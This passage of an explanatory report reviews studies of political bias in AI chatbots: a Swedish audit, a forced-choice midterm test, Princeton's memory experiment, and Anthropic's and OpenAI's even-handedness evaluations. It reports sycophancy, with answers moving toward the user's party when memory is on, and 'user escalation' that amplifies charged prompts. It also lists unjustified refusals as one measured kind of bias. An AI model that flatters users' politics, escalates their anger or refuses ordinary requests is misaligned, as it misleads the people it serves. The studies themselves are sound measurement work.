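| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |
| Allow the deportation of dual citizens | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | 1.36 | 0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | 1.07 | 0.36 |

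Grok was more conservative than the other models on both gender proposals. It was less favourable to the third gender and more favourable to repeal. A greater readiness to agree cannot alone explain this, because it would have raised Grok's scores on both.

The other models' scores on the same two proposals are harder to read as political views, because on average these models supported both a third legal gender and the repeal of an existing reform. The prompts may be part of the reason. Bruinsma and colleagues' example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a supportive answer. No model opposed any proposal in most of its responses to neutral prompts. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the scores.

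Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents Grok as the one exception. One measure supports this, as Grok's ranking of the proposals correlated least with those of the other models (0.63 on average, compared with 0.77 to 0.82 for the others). But GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, had the largest average difference from the other models, at 0.43 points, while Grok's was 0.35. GPT gave mostly neutral responses on 77 of the 107 proposals, and Grok gave wholly supportive ones on 50.

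The scale also partly explains the finding about the middle ground. Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with the eight parties in parliament, whose positions they coded as −2, −1, 1 or 2. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, though Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. A model that wrote only neutral text would score zero everywhere, so its distance from a party would depend only on how often the party took strong positions. It would appear closest to the mildest party, whether that party was left or right, and its distances would all lie between 1 and 2, as the real models' did. After correction for the number of comparisons, no model's distances to any two parties differed by a statistically significant amount.

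Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects Grok's results with Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. The audit provides evidence of a difference in that direction, but xAI's target is not public, so it is unclear whether Grok overshot it. On repealing the Gender Recognition Act, Grok came close to the top of the scale, alongside the Christian Democrats and the nationalist Sweden Democrats. But across all the issues with party positions, it was nearer to the Social Democrats than to the Sweden Democrats.

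Explicit requests had much larger effects than any default lean. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, between 83% and 93% of each model's texts supported it. When the prompt called it a bad idea, 97% to 99% opposed it. Models that usually wrote balanced text took a side almost every time a user asked them to, which is compliance with a writing task and not sycophancy.

The language model's labels still need checking, because the planned comparison with human coders was unfinished. Each prompt also ran only once, at temperature zero, outside the companies' own apps.

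### One name and no hedging

An October 2026 test on the US midterm elections found far more extreme results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's report on the test. Convovo, a research studio, ran it on nearly 500 races, using a prompt that asked whom to vote for, demanded one name and forbade hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%.

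A forced choice, like greedy decoding, can turn a slight lean into a nearly unanimous one, so the test measures how consistently each model leaned, not how strongly. Local opinion had some influence, at least on Grok, which named the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts (65%). GPT named the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%).

The sources the models found may explain part of the gap. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts on X in 41%. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

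### ChatGPT in voters' own accounts

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, avoided that objection by testing ChatGPT inside people's accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension. The extension sent the same questions through each account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for.

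Two language models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of whether memory had been on. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the team measured ordinary variation by comparing pairs of answers given without memory. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than these pairs did, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.

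Memory moved the answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If the ratings follow bell curves with equal spreads, a random answer with memory would lean further towards that party than a random answer without it about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

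This is evidence against claims that chatbots greatly amplify their users' politics in ordinary use. It also contrasts with Convovo's test, in which the prompt gave the models no polite way to avoid a recommendation. When OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update in 2025, it said it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. The Princeton result suggests that memory can slightly increase sycophancy in political answers, though some of that effect may be reasonable tailoring to what a user cares about.

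The true effect of personal information could be larger than 0.10. Even with memory off, a model can often see a user's name and approximate location, so the comparison answers may already have reflected some personal information. The researchers also wrote the questions, and users who write their own may reveal their views more plainly. The average can also be small even if a few users' answers moved a great deal. But the evidence for movement towards the user's party is only moderately strong (p < 0.05), and the researchers warn that their figures may change.

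They had published a version nine days earlier, which Tameez (2026) quotes in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* In that version, answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. A separate group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is studying the same subject. Its members told Hsu that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (*Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

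### The developers' own tests

Developers can test for slant before a release, and two of them have published their methods. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making the same request from opposing political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' approach to healthcare, and the other for one defending the Republicans'. A pair passes if the model gives both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

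Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic treats the first four as about equal. The Claude models had a system prompt asking for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so the scores are not a like-for-like comparison of the underlying models.

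Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. It agreed with GPT-5, another grader, on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people on a similar task. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

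Grok's high score is compatible with its results in Sweden. Anthropic asked the models to help each side in turn, and Bruinsma and colleagues also found that Grok argued for or against a proposal on request. Its lean appeared when the prompt did not name a side.

This kind of test also cannot detect amplification that affects both sides equally. Suppose mild supporters and mild opponents of a road charge each ask a chatbot for help, and it writes both of them a furious speech. The two replies could pass because they match in depth and effort. Anthropic's second measure would catch some of this, because it records whether a reply acknowledges opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

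OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) directly measures "user escalation", which is language that mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the prompt. It also measures four other kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

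On neutral and slightly slanted questions, the models showed little or no bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Escalation was among the three most common forms of bias, while dismissing the user was rare, which suggests that the models went along with charged questions more often than they pushed back. But the overall score, which runs from 0 (no bias) to 1, does not measure direction. It combines replies that amplify the user's stance with replies that express an opposing opinion, so the larger effect of liberal questions does not by itself show that the answers moved further left.

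OpenAI reported that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30% compared with earlier models. The worst scores for those models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, so a 30% reduction would be about 0.04 points for o3 and 0.03 for GPT-4o. GPT-5 also graded the answers, and even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

The company also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses had nothing to do with politics. If 1% did, bias could still appear in almost 1% of political answers, and at a higher rate among people who ask angry questions.
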